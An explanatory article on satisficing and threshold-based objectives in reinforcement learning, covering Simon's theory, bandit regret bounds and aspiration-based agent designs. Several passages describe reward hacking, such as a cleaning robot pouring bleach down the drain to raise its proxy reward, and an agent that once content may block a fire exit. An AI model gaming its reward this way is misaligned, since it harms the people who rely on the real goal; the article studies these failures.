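# Satisficing and acceptability thresholds in reinforcement learning agents

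## What does it mean for a learning agent to settle for good enough?

Satisficing means accepting an option because it meets a minimum standard, whether or not it is the best. The social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea between 1947 and 1956 to describe how people and firms decide when a problem is too complicated for them to find the best option. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Designers normally train the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Some researchers have instead given agents a minimum to reach, either as the whole goal or as a condition to meet while pursuing another goal. This minimum is set by an acceptability threshold, a number that an action, plan or outcome must reach to count as acceptable, or stay under if lower values are better.

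### Simon's alternative to the optimum

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to a puzzle he met in 1934–35 while studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed the playgrounds jointly, and their heads seemed to agree on the objectives, yet they argued continually over how to divide money between upkeep and supervising play. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in either use. They could not, because nobody had measured what a dollar did in either use, and because one of them pictured a playground as a patch of green in the city and the other as a place for children to play with adult help. Simon generalised the difficulty in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). The classical theory of choice assumes a person who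 knows every alternative, can compute what follows from each, and can rank the results on one consistent scale. Simon wanted a theory for people who meet none of those conditions.

Simon formalized this idea in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, replacing a finely graded scale of pay-offs with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In his example, a person selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price, so any offer above that is satisfactory and any offer below it is not. The obvious objection is that this scale treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers in hand, since offers can come one at a time and each may need an answer before the next arrives. If two satisfactory offers do come on the same day, the seller in his model takes the higher. He added that the two-valued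 scale is a fair approximation to the graded one when extra money matters less and less to the seller.

Simon built a decision rule from this scale. The agent identifies a set of satisfactory outcomes, then searches for an action whose every possible outcome falls within that set, and takes the first one it finds. This saves computation. Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves, eight a side, allows something like 10²⁴ legal variations, and found that he could get by with examining fewer than 100. The rule doesn't guarantee that such an action exists or is unique. For the case where none exists, he let the threshold fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find.

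*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) dates the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", to a 1956 paper that Simon illustrated with a mathematical model of foraging. Simon called what is now known as a threshold an "aspiration level", a phrase he borrowed from psychologists. The wording matters a little because "aspiration" on its own has since come to mean a target that an agent tries to hit, rather than a minimum that it may exceed.

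How well satisficing works depends on what the decision-maker knows. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of research in economics, psychology and management. They found that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. A learning agent falls between these cases because it starts without knowing the probabilities and gradually learns about them. Simon's grounds for satisficing therefore get weaker the longer it learns.

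### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent acts in an environment, which at any moment is in some state. The agent picks an action, the environment passes to a new state (often partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. Take a robot that delivers parcels. Its state is its position, its load and the time of day, its actions are the streets it can turn into, and it receives a reward of 1 for every parcel it hands over. One working day makes up an episode, and the total reward collected over the episode is the return:

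G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. (Many systems also give later rewards less weight, which changes nothing below.)

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. The same policy yields different returns on different days because of traffic and absent customers, so the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, E[G], which is its average return. The ordinary goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest E[G].

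For a single decision there is a narrower quantity, the action value or Q-value. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s now and following a given policy afterwards. It obeys a simple recursion:

Q(s, a) = E[r + V(s′)]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus V(s′), the expected return from the next state s′ onwards. An agent can therefore compute the value of early decisions from the value of later ones. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) use the same calculation in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, but they call reward "Delta" and return "Total" because they do not assume that more of either is always desirable.

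The simplest problem of this kind has one state and one decision, which the agent makes repeatedly. Researchers call it a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine with its lever. The agent chooses among several arms, each of which gives a random reward whose average the agent does not know. A robot that picks one of several fixed routes every morning faces a bandit problem.

### Two reasons to stop short of the maximum

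Simon's reason for settling for good enough was that searching for the best option takes time and effort. A delivery robot that knows nothing about its routes has to drive each of them many times to find out which is best, and its deliveries suffer on the days it tries a bad one. If it stops at the first route that is good enough, it doesn't have to test the rest. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) explains that a satisficing agent explores until it finds an action whose value exceeds the threshold, then keeps choosing that action, so it need not search all the actions for the optimum.

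Deciding optimally when to stop searching requires a lot of information. An optimiser would have to weigh the resources each further trial uses against its likely benefit, and stop when the resources outweigh the benefit. In Simon's example of selling a house, the best acceptance price for today equals the price the seller can expect from refusing today's offers and setting the best acceptance price on every later day. To compute it, the seller needs virtually complete information about the distribution of future offers, and a seller who knew that much would have little left to search for. Simon supposed that a seller without this information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

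The other reason, which would hold even if search took no effort, is that designers can seldom write down what they want as a number, so they reward something measurable that stands in for it. This stand-in is called a proxy reward, and an agent can increase it without getting closer to the real goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of research problems, gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Under ordinary circumstances, the robot's success is proportional to the amount of bleach it uses, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. A robot that maximises this reward may use more bleach than the office needs, or simply pour it down the drain.

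Suppose, as an invented example, that two litres a week keep the office clean. Reward and cleanliness then rise together up to two litres, but a robot that uses twenty collects ten times the reward in an office that is no cleaner. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the real goal stops improving, here two litres. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. A comment in the forum discussion *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer* explains that a proxy is approximately right only in a certain range of situations, and strong optimisation moves the world out of that range. Over-optimisation can also damage something the objective omits entirely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program tasked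 with winning money on the stock market, whose objective contains no term for causing a market crash.

Better proxies would help, but only up to a theoretical limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, only trivial pairs of rewards meet this condition, so designers must restrict the available policies, limit the optimisation, or give up optimising rewards. A threshold is one way to limit the optimisation. Some such limit is already needed in practice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, as already a major issue in production systems.

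People who write about satisficing agents often conflate these motives, which have opposite implications when an agent can get a better option without further effort. Suppose the agent has settled on one option and is then offered another with a far higher reward. If the threshold was set to save search, the agent should take the new option, as Simon's seller takes the higher of two offers. But if it was set because the reward is only a proxy, the agent should leave the new option alone, since an unusually high reward is a reason for suspicion.

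Simon comes closer to the second motive in a remark about management science. He observed that decision-makers can satisfice either by finding a satisfactory solution for a fairly realistic model of the world or by finding the optimum for a simplified one. On that account, an agent that maximises a proxy reward is already a kind of satisficer, with the reward function as its simplified model. Simon thought that the optimum of a simplified model would be, at best, satisfactory in reality, but in the bleach example it is unsatisfactory.

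Setting a threshold on a proxy also doesn't make it a better measure of the intended goal. A cleaning robot required to use exactly two litres of bleach a week can meet that target by pouring the bleach down the drain, without cleaning anything.

### Six places for a threshold

A designer who has settled on a threshold still has to decide what to apply it to, and "satisficing" turns out to be a name for several different agents. A small invented case is enough to tell them apart. The delivery robot chooses one of three routes each morning:

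| Route | Parcels delivered in a day | Mean | Mean if only the first 5 count | Chance of at least 5 | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 6 | 6 | 5 | 100% | 0.2% |
| B | 10 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 70% | 1% |
| C | 12 with probability 0.8, otherwise 4 | 10.4 | 4.8 | 80% | 5% |

A maximiser takes route C, which has the highest mean. But the operator may need only 5 parcels a day, a threshold we call S.

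The plainest version is a floor under the expected return. The agent may follow any policy for which

E[G] ≥ S

With S = 5 all three routes qualify, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one over another, so critics say it leaves the agent's behaviour undetermined. Reverdy and colleagues measure failure in a bandit by how far the chosen arm's mean reward falls below the threshold, with zero for any arm at or above it. By that measure the robot does equally well on A, B and C. The number of routes excluded depends on where the threshold is set. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a study of bandit problems, sets it midway between the best mean and the second best. For the robot this would be 8.7 parcels, so only route C would qualify and the satisficer would do exactly what the maximiser does.

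Another possibility is to cap the return, so that parcels beyond the fifth earn nothing, and to have the agent maximise what remains:

maximise E[min(G, S)]

Route A earns the full 5 every day. Route C averages 4.8, because it loses one parcel on each bad day, and B averages 3.5. The agent takes A. It is still a maximiser, but its reward levels off. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists reward capping among possible remedies for reward hacking, because a cap removes the appeal of strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous reward, but adds that a cap cannot stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The paper also warns that the cap may have to apply to total reward rather than to the reward at each step. A robot that can earn at most 1 an hour still gains by working through the night unless its total for the day is capped.

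The agent could also attend only to whether it reaches the threshold, and make this as likely as possible:

maximise P(G ≥ S)

Route A always reaches 5 parcels, so this agent takes A as well. It differs from the agent with the capped return in how it treats falling short of 5. Suppose one route always delivers 4 parcels, and another delivers 5 on three days out of four and nothing on the fourth. The agent with the capped return takes the first route, because it averages 4 parcels a day and the second averages 3.75. The agent that maximises the probability of reaching 5 takes the second, because its chance of doing so is 75% rather than zero. It counts a day with 4 parcels as a failure, the same as a day with none.

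Both agents pick route A, which has the lowest collision risk, but they pick it because its deliveries are steady. Collisions appear in neither formula. If the threshold is lowered to 4 parcels, C always reaches it too, and both agents are indifferent between A and C, although C has twenty-five times the collision risk. If the threshold is raised to 7, which A can never reach, both agents choose C. Reverdy and colleagues show why for arms whose rewards follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ. Ranking these arms by their chance of reaching the threshold S is the same as ranking them by (m − S)/σ. A smaller spread increases this ratio when an arm's mean is above the threshold, but a larger spread increases it when the mean is below, which gives the agent a reason to choose a more variable arm.

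An agent that is to avoid collisions needs collisions in its objective. The usual device is a constraint, a condition that the policy must satisfy while it maximises something else. Let K be a cost, here 1 on a day with a collision and 0 on any other day, and let d be the limit on its average:

maximise E[G] subject to E[K] ≤ d

Setting d at 1% rules out route C, however many parcels it delivers. Of the two remaining routes, B has the higher mean, so the robot takes B. Alternating between A and C at an average risk of 1% would deliver about 6.7 parcels a day, compared with 7 for B. How a learning algorithm enforces such a limit is a separate problem.

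The constraint and the objective can also swap roles. If the robot must deliver 5 parcels on average and otherwise minimise collisions, it chooses A. Simon had already noted that a minimum pay-off can serve as a constraint in linear programming, alongside the other inequalities that any workable plan must satisfy, such as a ceiling on the work force. A threshold is feasible if at least one available policy can meet it. If none can, the constraint alone doesn't determine what the agent should do instead.

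Thresholded lexicographic ordering supplies one. A lexicographic ordering ranks objectives as a dictionary ranks letters, so that a lower objective counts only among options that are equally good on the higher ones. Exact ties are rare, and a plain ordering of this kind would hardly ever get past its top objective. The threshold creates ties, by treating everything above S as equally good:

rank policies by min(E[G], S), and break ties by the lowest E[K]

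All three routes score 5 on the capped objective, and the robot breaks the tie in favour of A. C scores a full 5 here because the cap applies to the average, whereas the capped return limited each day's result and gave C only 4.8. A constraint of 5 parcels leads to the same choice, but the two methods differ when the threshold is out of reach. If the threshold is 11 parcels a day, no route satisfies the constraint, while the ordering selects C, the route that comes nearest, whatever its collision risk. If the designer ranks safety first and treats any risk up to 1% as equally good, the robot takes B.

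Simon proposed a related rule for choices with several pay-offs and no common scale. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and look for a job that meets them all. Simon did not rank the minimums, so his rule, unlike the ordering, does not determine which of two acceptable jobs to take or which minimum to give up when no job meets them all.

The remaining form replaces the minimum with a target T, which the agent should hit on average:

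E[G] = T

The robot now fails if it exceeds the target as well as if it falls short. A target of 5 parcels is not feasible, because even the robot's worst route averages 6 and no mixture of routes can average less. The feasible targets run from 6 to 10.4. The robot can meet a target of 7 by always taking B, with a collision risk of 1%, or by taking A on about 77% of days and C on the rest, with an average risk of about 1.3%. Several policies can therefore meet the same target, and a designer can choose the safest.

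Dima and colleagues widen the target to a set and allow several quantities at once. In their example, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any proportion, for at most one euro each. This requires no exchange rate between oranges, apples and euros, because the set already contains the permitted trade-offs. A minimum of S is the special case in which the set runs from S to the best the agent can achieve.

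### What has to meet the standard

"At least 5 parcels" is ambiguous even after the designer has picked a formula, because a standard can apply to the average, to every episode, or to every action.

Route B meets a standard of 5 parcels a day on average but delivers nothing on three days out of ten. Whether this is tolerable depends on whether the recipients can go a day without parcels. Reverdy and colleagues give the example of an animal that must eat a certain amount each day and makes many small foraging decisions to do so. No single decision matters, so a threshold on the mean reward per decision is appropriate. The mean is unsuitable if each decision determines whether the animal eats that day. For such cases they use a double threshold, under which a reward is good enough if it reaches a level M, and an option is good enough if it produces such rewards with a probability of at least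 Π. With M at 5 parcels and Π at 75%, routes A and C qualify and B does not. With Π at 100%, only A qualifies, and the standard becomes Simon's original rule, which accepts an action only if every possible outcome is satisfactory.

A standard for actions applies to each decision along the way. The natural test uses action values. After adding the parcels already delivered, the robot may take an action only if

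Q(s, a) ≥ S

Suppose the robot takes route C and discovers at its first stop, before delivering anything, that this is one of the bad days and it can deliver at most 4 parcels. At dawn, the action value of taking route C was 10.4, well above the threshold of 5. Now no action reaches 5, so every way of continuing the route fails the test that the route passed at dawn. On a good day, once the robot has delivered its fifth parcel, every action passes, even blocking a fire exit for the rest of the afternoon.

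## When does a satisficing agent stop looking for something better?

A delivery robot that stops searching at the first route that seems good enough can settle on a poor one, because it learns a route's average performance only by driving it, and a run of lucky days can make a poor route look good. Researchers have mostly studied when it is safe to stop using multi-armed bandits, problems in which the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. When it is safe to stop depends partly on how one counts mistakes.

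### Regret and satisficing regret

The usual count is called regret. Let m* be the mean reward of the best option and m_t the mean reward of the option that the agent picks on trial t. Over T trials,

regret = Σ (m* − m_t)

Satisficing regret adds up the shortfalls below the threshold S instead:

satisficing regret = Σ max(S − m_t, 0)

Routes A, B and C in the earlier example average 6, 7 and 10.4 parcels a day. If S is 7, a day on A adds 4.4 to the regret but only 1 to the satisficing regret. A day on B adds 3.4 to the regret and nothing to the satisficing regret. A day on C adds nothing to either, and its extra parcels cannot make up for a day on A. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of an operator who tunes a cloud service so that at least 99% of requests are answered within a time limit. Each configuration that misses the target gives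 some users worse service, which a better configuration next week doesn't undo.

Ordinary regret never stops growing. Reverdy and colleagues cite a proof by Lai and Robbins that an agent solving the standard problem must try each inferior option a number of times that grows at least in proportion to log T. The agent has to keep checking these options because their poor results might be bad luck. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and one option is 0.1 worse on average than the best, the formula gives about 2,800 trials of that option in the first million.

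### How sure does the agent have to be?

Reverdy and colleagues built a family of eight objectives out of three choices. The threshold can apply to an option's mean reward or to each single reward. It can be so high that only the best option meets it, or low enough for several to do so. And the agent can insist on certainty that its option is good enough, or accept a probability above 1 − δ, where δ is a tolerance that the designer sets. For thresholds M on the mean reward, this gives four problems:

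| | Only the best option meets M | Several options meet M |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty (δ = 0) | Standard bandit | Satisfaction in mean reward |
| Confidence above 1 − δ | δ-sufficing | (M, δ)-satisficing |

The other four problems use the double threshold described earlier.

In their account, whether an agent stops exploring depends on the confidence it requires, 1 − δ. No finite number of trials can make it certain, so it explores forever if δ = 0 but stops after a finite time if δ is above zero. The number of trials it needs grows at least in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the distance between an option's mean reward and the threshold. Halving ε quadruples this number, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99.75% only doubles it.

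Part of this advantage comes from how regret is scored. Reverdy and colleagues count no regret once the agent is confident enough that its choice is acceptable, even if it is wrong. An agent that is 96% sure a poor route is acceptable could drive it every day and accumulate no regret. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi make this objection in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* and use the ordinary definition of regret for their own results.

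Reverdy and colleagues also concluded that satisficing regret must grow with log T when δ is zero, just as ordinary regret does. *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning* (Michel, 2024), an internship report supervised by Ronald Ortner, showed that this is wrong. The proof by Reverdy and colleagues borrowed a result about agents that play several options at once and so have to identify all the best ones, whereas a satisficer has to find only one.

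Michel's counterexample is a very simple algorithm. The agent tries every option once. After that, if any option's observed mean is at least S, it plays the one with the highest observed mean, and otherwise it picks an option at random. Suppose the best option lies g above the threshold, and rewards range from 0 to 1. An option that lies d below the threshold then contributes at most

d + 2/d + 2d/g²

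to the expected satisficing regret. With d = 0.2 and g = 0.1 this comes to about 50, and T does not appear in it, so the limit is the same after a thousand trials or a billion. It works because luck runs out quickly. The chance that an option's observed mean is off by a given amount shrinks exponentially with the number of trials, and the sum of all those chances is finite. The bound does need some margin. It rises to about 170 if g is 0.05, and if the threshold equals the best mean there is no constant bound at all.

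The agent can stop making mistakes without ever being certain that it has stopped. It stays with an option only while the observed mean is at least S, and otherwise goes back to searching. Committing permanently would be worse because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that explores first and then commits always has some chance of having picked a bad option. If that chance is 1% and the bad option falls short by 0.2 per trial, the expected loss over a million trials is 2,000.

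Michel's simple algorithm assumes that the threshold is feasible. He gave a second algorithm for agents that don't know whether it is. When every option looks inadequate, this algorithm falls back on UCB1, a standard method that plays the option with the highest plausible mean. The second algorithm's satisficing regret is constant if the best mean exceeds the threshold, and its ordinary regret grows only with log T if it doesn't. In a simulation with 20 options and a threshold of 0.8, it soon stuck to a good option, while UCB1 kept trying poor ones.

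### The RS rule

Random search is a crude way to look for a good option. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi studied a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing, or RS, which decides both where to search and when to settle using one score:

score = n(E − R)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, E is the option's mean reward so far, and R is the threshold. The agent always picks the option with the highest score.

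Take R = 0.5 and two options, one tried 10 times and the other twice. If both have averaged 0.4, their scores are

10 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −1 and 2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.2

and the agent picks the less-tried option. That makes sense, because two disappointing trials say little about an option and ten say rather more. If both have averaged 0.6, the scores become

10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1 and 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2

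and the agent picks the more-tried option, whose good record is less likely to be luck. The name of the rule refers to this switch from seeking risk below the threshold to avoiding it above.

Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Each time the agent tries it, its score changes by p − R on average, and the other scores stay the same. The score of an adequate option therefore tends to rise with play, while that of an inadequate option tends to fall until another option scores higher. The worst options' scores fall fastest. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi used this kind of reasoning to prove that if at least one option exceeds R, the agent eventually picks only options that do.

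Their second result is that ordinary regret stays below a fixed limit if R lies between the means of the best and second-best options. For two options that pay with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the limit is about 50 lost rewards, and for 0.501 and 0.499 it is about 500. This doesn't contradict Lai and Robbins, because R gives the agent information that their agents lack. To set R, a designer would have to know roughly how good the best option is without knowing which one it is. The proof also relies on approximations, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi admit in a footnote that the limit may be inaccurate, though regret stayed under it in their simulations. With 100 options and R between the two highest means, RS also had far lower regret than a rule that, like Michel's simple algorithm, searches at random.

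When no option's average reward reaches the threshold, every option's score falls. The agent keeps picking the option with the highest score, so the scores fall together. This requires each option's share of the trials to be inversely proportional to the gap between its average reward and the threshold. If the threshold R is 1 and two options give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the agent picks the better option five times as often as the worse one. It continues to pick the worse option in one trial out of six indefinitely, so it earns about 400 fewer rewards in every 6,000 trials than it would by always picking the better one.

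Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi examined this case in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*. They showed that RS ranks options exactly as if it valued each one at

(1 − ρ)R + ρE

where ρ is the option's share of all trials so far. An option that has averaged 0.2 against a threshold of 0.6 has a value of 0.4 while it accounts for half the trials, but 0.58 once its share has dropped to 5%. The agent has forgotten nothing, yet an option it has abandoned comes to look nearly good enough. In simulations with eight options and a threshold of 1, the regret of plain RS grew in a straight line. A version that lowers the threshold as evidence comes in did much better, and also had lower regret than SAT-UCB⁺, a rival satisficing algorithm. The earlier proof doesn't cover this version, because the adjusted threshold need not end up between the best two means.

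### SELECT and very large sets of options

Michel's bound contains a term 2/d for each inadequate option, where d is how far the option falls below the threshold. This causes no problem with twenty well-separated options. But a shop setting a price can choose any number in a range, and some prices will fall just short of the threshold. An option with d = 0.001 adds at least 2,000 to the bound, and there may be infinitely many such options.

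Feng and colleagues designed an algorithm called SELECT to avoid the problem. It works in rounds, and borrows an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm suited to the set of options. If that algorithm's regret grows like √T, then in round i SELECT runs it for 4ⁱ trials and draws one of those trials at random. The option played on that trial becomes the candidate. A good algorithm spends most of its trials near the best option, so the candidate is probably near it too. SELECT then plays the candidate another 4ⁱ times to collect data. After that it keeps playing the candidate for as long as

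observed mean − √(4 log n / n) ≥ S

where n counts the data on the candidate in this round. If the left side drops below S, the next round begins.

The subtracted term is a safety margin for bad luck. In round 5, with 1,024 data points, a candidate has to beat the threshold by about 0.16 to pass its first test. By round 8, the required margin is less than 0.03. Strict tests reject some adequate candidates early on, but they reject inadequate ones almost at once, including those just below the threshold. The forced sampling is needed because a candidate with little data would nearly always fail.

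If the best option exceeds the threshold, SELECT's expected satisficing regret stays below a constant that depends on the best option's margin over S, and no longer on how close the inadequate options come to S. With the √T algorithm above, halving the margin roughly doubles the bound. Once the rounds are long enough to show the margin clearly, each further round has at most a one-in-four chance of ending, so the search soon stops. If the threshold isn't feasible, SELECT eventually rejects every candidate, and the rounds keep getting longer. Feng and colleagues proved that ordinary regret is then sublinear, so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero. This regret matches the borrowed algorithm's up to logarithmic factors.

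An algorithm whose average satisficing regret stays constant can still do very badly on a few runs. Feng and colleagues found that SELECT's satisficing regret can have a heavy tail, meaning that runs with large total regret are too common. Their variant, SELECT-LITE, makes such runs much rarer and raises the expected satisficing regret only by a constant. The same combination isn't possible for ordinary regret, because algorithms whose expected regret grows only with log T necessarily have heavy tails.

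### Limited budgets and limited time

Trials often use up a resource, such as stock or fuel. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) extends SELECT, by the same researchers, to agents with a fixed budget. It shows that such an agent can have zero ordinary regret and still have satisficing regret. Suppose an agent has T trials and a budget of T/2, and on each trial it can either spend one unit for a reward of 1 or do nothing for a reward of 0. Alternating between the two options earns the best possible average, 1/2, so the agent's ordinary regret is zero. With a threshold of 1/4, however, each of the T/2 idle trials falls short by 1/4, so its satisficing regret is T/8.

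Feng and colleagues calculate satisficing regret from the mean reward of a randomised choice. An agent that tosses a coin on each trial therefore has no satisficing regret as long as the budget lasts, even though it earns nothing on about half its trials. Their measure suits someone who cares about the odds on each trial, but would mislead someone who needs a reward every time.

Coin-tossing can also exhaust the budget early by chance, so the extended algorithm holds back a reserve of roughly √T units. It builds its candidate by averaging the choices of an existing algorithm and mixing in some inaction, then tests the candidate's reward and budget consumption. If an acceptable policy exists within the budget, the algorithm's expected satisficing regret is constant. Otherwise, its ordinary regret is still sublinear.

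An agent may also settle for less than the best because time is short. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) considers an agent that values early rewards more than late ones and accepts any option within a distance D of the best. The paper's simplest example has K options, each with a fixed reward drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so one trial reveals an option's value. Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, keeps trying new options while it has seen only a small part of the K. If K is infinite, it never repeats one. An agent that settles for the first reward of at least 0.9 needs about ten trials, however many options there are.

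Russo and Van Roy weight each trial α times as much as the one before. With infinitely many options and α = 0.99, Thompson sampling has an expected weighted regret of 50, and a suitably chosen threshold reduces it to 10 or less. These figures are for ordinary regret, so satisficing does better here even on the measure an optimiser tries to minimise. Their satisficing regret differs from the one above because it lets a surplus on one trial offset a shortfall on another.

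The example also comes closest to Simon's picture of a seller who takes the first good offer. In Michel's worst-case analysis, the agent still explores every option, but the threshold keeps it from rechecking them endlessly.

### When actions have lasting effects

In a Markov decision process, the general setting with many states, an action can affect which options are available later, unlike in a bandit. For example, driving to the depot earns no reward itself but makes the next ten deliveries possible. Michel calls a policy satisfactory if its long-run average reward reaches the threshold, because counting every action whose reward falls below it as a mistake would penalise good plans.

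He obtained a guarantee only for environments where the state and action determine the next state. If the threshold is feasible (the theorem as printed reverses the inequality in this condition), the expected number of steps the agent spends on unsatisfactory policies stays below a constant. That constant can be very large, about 3.3 million steps for ten states, four actions and gaps of 0.1 on either side of the threshold. Treating each policy as a separate option in a bandit would be even less practical, since even this small problem has over a million policies.

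Michel left open the case of random transitions. According to Feng and colleagues, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner have since proved bounded satisficing regret for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Feng and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and others showing that a constant bound may be impossible when rewards drift over time. Drift is common outside the laboratory, and an agent that has settled on one route is unlikely to detect that another has improved.

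For large problems there are experiments but no such proofs. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, combined RS with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values. Such an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it cannot count trials. Their method, RS², instead estimates how familiar an action is from how similar the current state is to earlier states in which the agent took that action.

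The designer sets one target for the whole episode, and the method derives a threshold for each state from it:

threshold = β × target + (1 − β) × highest action value

Here β is the fraction by which the agent's recent average return falls short of the target. With a target of 195 and a recent average of 39, β is 0.8 and the agent explores widely. Once the average reaches 195, β is zero, the best action meets the threshold exactly, and exploration subsides.

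Tsuboya and colleagues tested RS² on balancing a pole on a cart and on finding the one rewarded end point among 49. RS² learned to balance the pole faster than a standard deep Q-network, with or without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and it outperformed both versions when the rewarded end point was hard to reach. These are small tasks, and the proofs for RS don't apply to them. The threshold governs only how the agent explores, while the network still estimates the values of a policy that maximises return.

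### Cheaper learning, same dangers

The proofs show that a feasible threshold with some margin can put a fixed limit on the expected reward lost while learning, whereas a maximiser's loss keeps growing. Harm appears in none of the formulas, so the proofs don't establish anything about it. The robot can drive the collision-prone route C every day with no satisficing regret, and a trial that ends in a crash adds no more regret than any other trial on the same route. A fixed limit on shortfalls also still allows some bad trials, any one of which could be a serious accident.

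The bounds also don't restrict what the agent does once it has found an adequate option. Michel's simple algorithm then plays whichever option has the highest observed mean, and SELECT finds its candidates by running a maximiser, so both tend to choose options with the highest rewards. RS tends to stay with the option it has tried most. If the reward is only a proxy and the highest-reward option exploits a flaw in it, RS may never try that option, while the other two tend to choose it. All three would have zero satisficing regret after finding an adequate option.

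## Can an agent be made to hit a target instead of exceeding it?

An agent that only has to meet a minimum has no reason to avoid exceeding it. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, replaces the minimum with an aspiration, which can be a single value or a range. The project's example is a climate-managing system that must keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of maximising some function of temperature and GDP.

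*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a series of posts edited by Heitzig (2024), sets out designs for agents that work with measures nobody wants to maximize, such as a temperature or a household's stock of apples. A satisficer, by contrast, has an objective where more is better.

### Passing the target from step to step

An agent can hit a target average by tossing a weighted coin at the start, then maximising or minimising for the rest of the episode depending on the result. With the right weighting, the average matches the target exactly. But a system that had to restore the pre-industrial climate this way might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The SatisfIA algorithm is designed to reach the same average through more moderate actions.

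It needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of every next state after every action. Before the episode starts, the agent works backwards from the end and computes the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still achieve from each state s. Call these V_min(s) and V_max(s), and call the corresponding limits after an action Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a). A target T is feasible exactly when it lies between V_min and V_max for the starting state. In each state the agent then goes through four steps:

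1. For every action a, it finds the value closest to T that lies between Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a). This becomes the action's own target, T_a.
2. It picks one action whose own target T₋ is at or below T, and one whose own target T₊ is at or above T.
3. It takes the higher of the two with probability p = (T − T₋)/(T₊ − T₋), and otherwise the lower. If both targets equal T, any probability will do.
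4. It observes the next state s′ and sets a new target at the same relative position in the new range:

λ = (T_a − Q_min(s, a)) / (Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a))

T′ = V_min(s′) + λ(V_max(s′) − V_min(s′))

In the designers' example, a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that arrives before the market closes on two trips out of three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Staying at home yields 0 apples, taking the bus yields between 2 and 4 on average, and walking yields between 3 and 6, so the three actions get targets of 0, 2.5 and 3. If the robot's two candidates are staying and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples.

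If the candidate actions are staying and taking the bus, the robot is certain to take the bus, because that action's target already equals 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, its new target is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, so it buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. If it arrives too late, its target is 0. The expected number of apples is two thirds of 3.75, or 2.5, as required.

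The same arithmetic works in general. Averaged over the possible next states, the rewards and the new lower limits add up to Q_min(s, a), and the rewards and the new upper limits add up to Q_max(s, a). A point at a fixed fraction between the limits therefore keeps its average. From this the designers prove that the expected total equals the target exactly, provided that the target is feasible, the model is correct, and the episode is finite and never returns to an earlier state. (Counting the time as part of the state takes care of the last condition.)

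The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the delivery robot has a target of 8 parcels and mixes routes A and C, believing that C averages 10.4. If C really averages 9, the robot will deliver about 7.4 parcels a day, and the algorithm does not correct the error.

The guarantee also covers only the average, so single episodes can miss the target by a lot. Step 1 limits the spread by leaving T unchanged wherever an action's range allows it. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and aims for one in total. With step 1, it buys an apple on exactly one of the days. If it instead rescaled the target for each action, as it does in step 4 for each state, it would buy an apple with probability 1/2 each day and end up with none or two half the time.

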